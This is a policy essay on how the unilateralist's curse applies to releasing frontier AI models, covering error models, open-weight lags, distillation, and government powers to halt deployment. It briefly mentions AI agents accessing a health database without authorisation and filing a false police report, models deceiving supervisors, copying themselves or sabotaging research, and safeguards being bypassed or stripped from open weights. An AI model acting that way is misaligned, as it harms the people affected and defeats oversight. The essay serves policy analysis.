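### How the risk grows with the number of actors

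In the paper's model, a step has a true value V* for everyone, which may be negative. Each of n actors estimates this value with a random error, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. When V* is negative, the chance that a given actor wrongly sees a benefit is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

where F(x) is the probability that an actor's error is below x. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one actor takes the harmful step is

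P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe. The chance that at least one deploys it is 41% with five developers, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which an action's true value is −1 and each actor estimates that value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each actor wrongly judges the action beneficial about 16% of the time, and at least one of five actors takes it about 58% of the time.

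Each actor in this model is as likely to guess too low as too high, so the average of many guesses would be close to the truth. But the outcome depends on the highest guess, which tends to be further from the truth in larger groups. The most optimistic of five actors overestimates the value by about 1.2 on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by about 1.9.

The optimistic case at the start gave a 70% chance that a developer and its rivals would all hold back. If five developers decided independently, each would need a 93% chance of holding back for the same result. Holding back for long is even harder, because a developer that waits this month must decide again next month. If each of the five had a 2% chance per month of wrongly going ahead, and decided independently each month, the chance that at least one did so within a year would be about 70%.

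Tan uses the same term for developers that rush to deploy because each believes only it can do so safely. That behaviour arises only in a race, where it matters who deploys first. In the original model, the step has the same value whoever takes it, so nobody gains by being first. Tan's proposal to share the prize would therefore not prevent an honest mistake.

Real developers face both problems. If each actor privately gained 0.5 from going ahead, it would do so whenever its estimate was above −0.5. Each would then take the harmful step about 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five did so would rise from 58% to 84%.

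### When developers share evidence and mistakes

Developers' errors are unlikely to be independent. They read the same research, hire one another's staff and often run similar tests. The paper's example can be extended by letting the actors' errors overlap:

| Number of actors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
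| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

Shared errors make it less likely that anyone goes ahead with a dangerous system. But if the errors are identical, whenever one developer wrongly goes ahead, they all do, and no cautious developer is left to disagree. With five actors, the chance that all are wrong rises from about 0.01% when their errors are independent to 16% when they are identical.

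Better evidence reduces the risk more reliably. If it halved the size of each actor's errors and those errors remained independent, the chance that at least one of five actors took the harmful step would fall from 58% to 11%. The curse is therefore weaker when the danger is well established than when informed people can still reasonably disagree.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who can each act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to offset the excess of harmful actions. They suggest several ways to follow it.

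The most obvious remedy is for actors to share data and reasoning before any of them acts. If five actors with independent errors averaged their estimates, they would wrongly take the step only about 1% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would still do so about 10% of the time, because averaging can't remove a mistake they all make. Sharing can also be slow, and the actors may still disagree afterwards. Sometimes disclosure is itself dangerous. For example, a developer might have to describe a new method of attack to prove that its model was dangerous.

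An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Bidders in an auction face a similar problem, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. In the paper's model of a group, where steps are as likely to be good as bad, each of two actors should take a step only if they estimate its value at above 0.54. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. This reduces the chance that one of the four takes a step worth −1 from about 50% to 9%, but it also raises the chance that they miss a step worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%.

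Developers can adopt this remedy without an agreement between companies, so antitrust law is no obstacle, but each must treat its rivals' restraint as evidence. Suppose a developer's own tests put the value of a release at 1. Given the paper's assumptions, its best estimate after allowing for error would be 0.5. If it then learned that four equally well-informed developers had each put the value below zero, its best estimate would fall to about −0.5, and it should hold back too. A developer that thinks only about the race would see the same restraint as a chance to get ahead.

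If the errors are independent, requiring a majority vote of the five actors reduces the chance of the harmful step from 58% to 3%. If they can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if most of the others would probably agree. Even an arbitrary rule helps. Letting only the tallest person decide reduces the risk to 16%, the same as for a single actor, though Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people would accept this rule.

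Scientists have sometimes deferred to a group. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. AI developers in several countries would lack the microbiologists' common profession and definite date for discussion.

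The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people could have gained the ability to take a step but chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote limited to those with the ability leaves out these people's judgement. This is a serious problem for AI, because people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build mostly don't found companies to build it. A vote among frontier developers would therefore exclude many of the most worried people.

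### The case against conformity

A principle that discourages people from acting alone will also discourage some good actions. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't. An employee who considered exposing a danger at an AI company might find that most colleagues disagreed, and the principle would then favour silence. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, who might well have wanted to know.

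Bostrom and colleagues also concede that the principle might not have improved history overall, since mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed made a good deal of progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, emphasizes this concession and argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already hold people back, so another reason to defer would slow progress nearly everywhere. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such pressures may have offset the curse in the past, but they think the pressures have weakened in science, which now rewards people for being original and first.

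The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but says that the harms there are widely understood and that well-meaning people acting alone are a minor factor. AI fits this description poorly, because its dangers are disputed and the people who run the leading companies say they are acting for the common good.

A commenter on the post warns of false majorities. If most people take their opinion from one guru, their agreement provides little more evidence than the guru's opinion alone, and a minority who reached the opposite view separately might deserve more weight. Agreement among AI companies could be similarly weak evidence if they all relied on one kind of safety test. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which means forming their own views but combining them before doing anything important.

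Requiring everyone's agreement can create the opposite bias, because any one member can block a good step. Bostrom and colleagues cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If a worthwhile joint pause needed the consent of six developers, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it not worthwhile, at least one would refuse 47% of the time. Majority rule would avoid most of these failures, but only if the outvoted developers complied.

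### How many developers could build a comparable model

How many developers matter depends on how long a halt has to last. In October, *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on Epoch AI's index of general ability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The concentration of computing power helps keep this group small. The newsletter's November issue reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

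Several more developers would catch up during a hold of six or seven months, and some of them publish open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the time between a closed model reaching a score and the release of an open model that matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Raschka compared only publicly available models, so open models are even further behind developers' private models.

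Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months in general ability since January. Estimates of the lag in cyberattack ability are slightly longer. In Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested earlier open models on 70 short security tasks and in simulated company networks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

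AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that this gap has broadly held since then, while downloadable models have become more capable. Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anyone could download Kimi seven months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5.

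So about three companies might be able to deploy a dangerous ability when it first appears. Within seven months, Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon could make it at least six. If each developer has the paper's 16% error rate and they err independently, the chance that at least one would wrongly deploy it is about 40% with three developers and 65% with six.

### What distillation does to the gap

A developer can catch up faster through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the work of discovering how to get such answers. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. An American official told Reuters in November that the US government saw distillation as the main reason the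 gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If followers rely heavily on distillation, withholding a model also slows the developers that would copy it. Suppose a follower could match a model four months after its release by distilling it, or ten months after the planned release date by working alone. Delaying the release by two months would delay the follower's model by two months. Keeping the model private would give everyone else the full ten months to prepare.

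Filters might slow the spread of particular abilities, because nobody can copy answers that a model refuses to give. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, was strong in general but weak at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to the US standards agency NIST.

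The evidence from other models is less clear. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a six-month-old American model in general ability and a four-month-old one in cyber ability, so it was closer to the frontier in the more dangerous skill. Z.ai built its successor, GLM-5.3, on the same base model and improved it only through further training. Z.ai says in its description of GLM-5.3 that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". A filter on American models may delay such abilities, but a developer can evidently also reach them without aiming for them.

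### Why nobody can recall published weights

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a useful test of restraint with an open-weight model. On 14 August the company said it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for such a delay.

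Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, and KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights were online by 28 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic kept their own limits on cyber abilities after release. Z.ai's protections included systems that screened requests and monitored the model's work, but someone who runs the weights on their own computers can leave those systems out.

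The remaining protection is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. AISI says people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. They can also share copies and run the model where nobody can monitor it. If OpenAI found a serious fault in Astra, it could block a user, tighten a filter or withdraw the model that day. Z.ai can publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

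GLM-5.3 soon built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, in a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues. It identified the flaws by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

This is an imperfect example of the curse. Z.ai had commercial reasons to publish, and its decision may have been right. KIberblick notes that GLM-5.3 was still worse than the best closed models at exploiting flaws, and defenders had had several months to prepare since Mythos Preview. Open weights also have benefits. AISI lists private hosting, lower costs and safety research that needs direct access to a model. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, an advocate of openness, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a small model that runs on their phones without a signal.

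The case does show that the more cautious companies could not decide the matter for everyone. Publication also lets far more people make later decisions, since each user can now choose whether to remove the model's refusals or let it act unsupervised on the internet. If 1,000 users each had an independent 1% chance of making a dangerous choice, at least one would almost certainly make one. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB, which KIberblick calls a brutal hardware hurdle, but many companies and well-funded criminals could meet that requirement.

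### When the curse has little force

Stuart Armstrong, first author of the racing model described earlier, accepted the mathematics of the curse but doubted that it often matters in practice. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should usually send it on for testing, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he thought future AI would combine all three.

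Some decisions about AI are more like the malaria drug case. A developer that offers a closed model to a few testers can withdraw it if they find a serious fault, so being too optimistic about it may do little harm. But the developer has to learn of the fault in time, and withdrawing the model would not help if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

The curse is also weak while only one or two developers have a dangerous ability. In the paper's example, the chance that someone goes ahead is 16% with one actor and 29% with two. A leading developer that recognises the danger early may therefore have a few months in which its own restraint is enough to prevent deployment, before open-weight developers catch up.

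A single authority over all the developers would remove the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company could no longer act alone. The authority could still make mistakes, and those mistakes would bind every developer. No national government has that authority over both Anthropic and Moonshot. Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can recreate the problem among countries, because the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to allow it.

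## Whether governments would step in

A government can bind every developer within its borders at once, including the most optimistic. To stop a deployment, it must learn of the danger, want to act, have a legal power that covers the model, meet the standard of proof for using that power, and act before the release.

Governments learn about dangerous models mostly from the developers. When OpenAI suspected in August 2026 that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level, it voluntarily told the Trump administration that it planned a delay, Axios reports. The European Commission had to reach an agreement with Anthropic to get access to its Mythos model. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the Commission confirmed the agreement on 1 June, nearly eight weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

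Officials also need the expertise to judge what developers tell them. A former member of President Trump's White House staff, who considers the risks serious, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the administration has too few technical experts to produce a good safety standard soon.

### Legal powers in December 2026

The European Union has the most explicit power to step in. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU), but only if its own evaluation has already raised serious and substantiated concern about such a risk. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide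 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the proposal did not delay its powers over general-purpose models. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases. A recall covers only the European market.

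Regulators have sometimes acted faster under data protection law. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT went offline in Italy within two days and returned about four weeks later. A regulator would struggle to use the same power against a model whose danger was unrelated to personal data.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets officials block a model. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for instance when a developer fails to follow its own safety framework. But the developer can rewrite that framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The newsletter *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* puts New York's maximum penalty at $3 million. Fines of this size would hardly affect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Trump also signed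 an order in December 2025 creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but developers take part voluntarily (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

China can stop a public service more easily. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering most chatbots to the public, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The assessments focus heavily on political content. The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, including those it uses only internally. It is unclear how far the rules apply to model weights that a developer posts on a foreign website.

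The United States has no federal law designed to stop a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, complained that no federal agency "has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". In June 2026 the administration used export controls instead.

| Jurisdiction | Power over a release | What officials must show | Speed |
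|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Can bar foreign nationals from a model through export controls; review before release is formally voluntary | A national security ground, with no court hearing first | Same day |
| California | Fines only under SB 53 | A breach of the reporting rules or of the developer's own framework | After the breach |
| New York | Fines only under the RAISE Act | A breach of the disclosure rules | From January 2027, after the breach |
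| European Union | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | That the step is necessary and appropriate | Usually ten working days or more; faster if urgent |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing, with no AI-specific power to block | Not applicable | Depends on the developer |
| China | Assessment before public launch; can suspend a service | A breach of security, content or registration rules | Before launch, or on finding a breach |

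### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded a licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

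Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying with American export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the case the first known use of these controls against a particular frontier model.

Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any special technique. Anthropic argued that applying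 the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government's letter gave no details that outsiders could check against the company's account.

Mythos 5 soon returned on a limited basis. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The restrictions had lasted 18 days.

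The case is strong evidence that the US government can get a frontier model off the market within hours, without a new law or a judge's approval. It is weaker evidence that officials would choose the right model because, if Anthropic's account is accurate, they stopped a system over abilities that competing models still on sale also had.

The order also covered less than it appeared to. It did not stop American employees from using the models inside the company, and other Americans lost access only because Anthropic did not separate its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider nationality checks, which could let a developer obey a similar order while still serving Americans. The same power might therefore stop less use next time.

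### The request to OpenAI

Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The Information reports that Altman told his staff the model would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. In a memo, he said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. This was formally a request, but OpenAI had just seen the government act against a competitor.

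Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes the reaction. David Sacks warned that the United States was abandoning a strategy of winning through innovation "at our peril". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said this was how to crash the American AI market. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called it "hugely bearish". Others objected mainly to the lack of rules. Mark Pincus, who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build when the target kept moving. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, thought government involvement was important if it balanced safety with broad access.

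After the June directive, Fortune (2026) pointed out that repeated restrictions could make people doubt whether Anthropic would stay at the cutting edge, just as it was preparing to sell shares.

Axios also reported that two evaluations had found Chinese systems to be as good as the best American models at cybersecurity. The UK institute's July estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap suggests that this was an overstatement. But a long American review would still let Chinese developers close a gap of that size.

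### The voluntary review

The administration's written policy was much milder than its actions in June. Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, but some industry officials wanted 14.

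The order Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that must approve new medicines. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the draft and the final order ruled out mandatory licensing.

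A review of cyber ability would probably catch a model like Astra, but it might miss one that was average at hacking and good at deceiving the people who supervise it.

Companies may still find it hard to refuse. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the framework "voluntary in form" but points to the substantial machinery behind it. Levi and colleagues add that developers that stay out may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts.

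In early August officials briefed a small group of companies on how the review would work but kept the framework private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, but according to one of Fortune's sources, officials had not made clear how capable a model had to be or which risks counted. Smaller developers feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with government approval. The framework also leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall if releasing them turns out to be a mistake.

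The government became more involved in the autumn. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, while the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By early December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

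### Penalties for a developer's own limits

A government can also punish a developer for restraint, as the Defense Department did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk over the company's limits on military use. Such a label treats a supplier as a possible threat to the systems it serves and can exclude it from defence work. Axios reports that critics thought OpenAI's deal with the department could allow surveillance of American citizens, one of the uses Anthropic had refused.

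The dispute was about how a customer could use a model, and Anthropic was not proposing a halt. The department also has a respectable argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide what a country's armed forces may lawfully do. But other developers will have noticed the penalty. In the earlier example of Carlsmith's rule, a company that would lose 1 unit by waiting a month waits whenever it puts the danger above 1%. If waiting also led the government to cancel contracts worth 3 units, waiting would be worth 6 and releasing would be worth 10 − 100q, so the company would release the model at any danger below 4%.

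Within a few months, the same administration penalised Anthropic for refusing some uses of its models and then ordered it to cut off other uses. Officials cited national security both times. They may therefore be quick to stop a model that helps foreign hackers, but slower to stop one that is useful to the military and dangerous for some other reason.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has considered several ways to give the government clearer power to stop unsafe AI models. In July, Representative Ted Lieu and his cosponsors proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would let the government block unsafe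 models and impose a duty of care on AI companies.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that existed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act is the strongest and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and published a discussion draft about two weeks later.

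Anthropic drafted its own AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could block one | Effect on state laws |
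|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary refuses release of an unacceptably dangerous model, or issues an emergency order | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without a licence | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
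| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Must first show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Would override some; Anthropic promised to reword this |

The June directive explains why Anthropic might want a judge involved. The company lost its newest products overnight because of evidence it never saw in writing, and the same government had already penalised it once. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts.

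Its proposed test is very demanding, though. If a court took it to mean that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the government could not stop a model with a 10% chance of causing one, even though society's limit in the earlier example was 0.1%. The word "imminent" is another obstacle, because a model that sabotages research or hides flaws in code might do its damage months later. Evidence strong enough to satisfy the judge might not exist until the harm had begun.

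In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests letting the government intervene first when an imminent threat goes beyond existing standards, with a court promptly reviewing the decision afterwards. A developer would lose some days of sales if the order was mistaken, but if a ruling were required first, a dangerous model could be released because the court was slow.

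The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which the government's evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if testing ran past a deadline. If the evaluator had too few staff to finish on time, the model could be released before testing was complete.

The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other bills in addressing dangers that arise inside AI companies. Evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, and the government could limit how fast a developer's AI capabilities grow. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

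Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's timetable its biggest problem. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. Even if it became law in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. By comparison, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 over eight months in 2026.

Political support has grown quickly. A bipartisan House draft in June from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By contrast, none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but a bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

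### The lawsuit seeking a halt

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. The nonprofits asked a judge to stop the developers from developing or deploying new models.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue in their complaint that both recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence are unlawful. No California statute bans either by name, so the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that existing law already prohibits them. They must also show that they have lost money or property themselves. In 2023, California's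 highest court made this easier for advocacy groups by accepting that staff time spent countering a practice can count as such a loss.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. It also lists incidents, including an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and another agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

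These statements make it hard for the companies to deny that they know of a serious danger. But a general warning about AI doesn't prove that a particular model is too dangerous to deploy, and a judge may be reluctant to halt deployment across a whole industry without such proof. If courts start to treat warnings as admissions, company lawyers will probably advise executives to give fewer of them, which would deprive governments of some of the information they depend on.

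Even if the case succeeded, an order would bind only the companies named in it, which do not include Amazon or the Chinese developers. By 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

### A model two weeks from release

Suppose an American developer announces on 7 December 2026 that its new model meets the highest danger threshold in its safety framework. The developer considers its safeguards adequate and plans to release the model worldwide on 21 December.

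The Commerce Department could act first by repeating the June directive that afternoon, on national security grounds and without going to court. The release would probably stop everywhere if the developer couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. Otherwise, the release might go ahead for Americans only. American staff could use the model in either case. Officials could also ask for a staged release, as they did with GPT-5.6, but the developer would have to agree.

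A voluntary 30-day review would end on 6 January, 16 days after the planned release. The Super Intelligence Force's deadline for hiring auditors would also fall after the release. None of the bills in Congress could help stop the release unless lawmakers passed one within two weeks.

If the European Commission told the developer on 7 December that it was considering a restriction, ten working days would end on 21 December, the day of the release. The Commission could move faster by treating the case as urgent, but it would have to justify the urgency, and the developer's own report would be its best evidence. A restriction would prevent only Europeans from buying the model.

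California's attorney general could ask a court for an emergency order under the Unfair Competition Law, without having to show financial loss. A judge can grant one within days. The attorney general would still have to identify an unlawful or unfair practice, which would be difficult if the developer had followed its framework. New York's law would not yet be in force. The UK could test the model if the developer agreed, then publish a warning.

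So one government, the United States, could almost certainly stop most of the release in time if a few officials in Washington decided to. They might also have less than two weeks to act. OpenAI released Astra two days after classifying it as Critical, although officials had known about OpenAI's concerns since August.

### How fast leaders might change course

The optimist can reply that existing law is a poor guide to what a frightened government would do. In June 2026, an administration that had promised to remove barriers to AI took a leading American model offline three days after its launch, using a law that Congress had not written for AI models. Few people would have expected this beforehand. Within six months the administration had also started approving one company's customers, created a body under the head of national intelligence and demanded outside audits. If leaders came to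 believe that a model might kill them and their families, they could presumably find the legal authority to stop it, and few companies would defy them.

This is a good argument about speed, and the June directive supports it. But the argument depends on leaders fearing the model itself. Many American officials fear losing to China at least as much, and one stated purpose of the June executive order is to strengthen American "global AI dominance". A leader who thinks China is about to build the same system faces the choice in Tan's model, where fear of a catastrophe may lead to haste. Trump's postponement of the May order also shows that a few calls from industry can delay a government that has already decided to act.

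Governments can start emergency action more easily than they can sustain it. Companies, investors and allied governments can all press them to end it, and the restrictions in June lasted less than three weeks. If a danger took a year to fix, keeping restrictions in place would require much more political will.

### Halts across borders

A government's order to halt deployment would not bind developers in other countries, so Moonshot and Z.ai could continue after an American halt, as OpenAI could after a Chinese one. The United States still has more influence than any other country because most of the world's frontier developers and AI computing power are there. If open-weight developers are four to seven months behind the frontier, an American halt could keep a new ability out of use for about that long, or possibly longer if those developers depend on copying American models. If repairs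 took a year, keeping the ability out of use until they were finished would require China's cooperation.

The government step in the earlier formula is therefore less likely than it looks, because it requires both the United States and China to act. Suppose each has a 70% chance of compelling its developers to stop. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that both countries halt is 49%. If an American halt raised the chance of a Chinese one to 90%, the chance of both would be 63%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why a government might want to arrange a joint halt before it needs one.

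In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't. No leading developer paused. In a shorter statement in October 2025, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Anthropic and OpenAI made milder proposals in June 2026, asking for the ability to slow down later. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the United States is well placed to shape global rules, partly because its government has classified intelligence and international partners that no company can match.

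The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. In 2025 its researchers drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the one California's SB 53 uses to define a frontier model. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Countries would register all but the smallest groups of AI chips and let inspectors check how their owners used them.

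Chips are sensible to monitor because few companies can make advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But better training methods reduce the computing power that a given ability requires. If that requirement fell to a third of its previous level each year, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, well below the ban's limit. The limit would have to keep falling, so the draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. Such research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, and restricting it would affect far more people.

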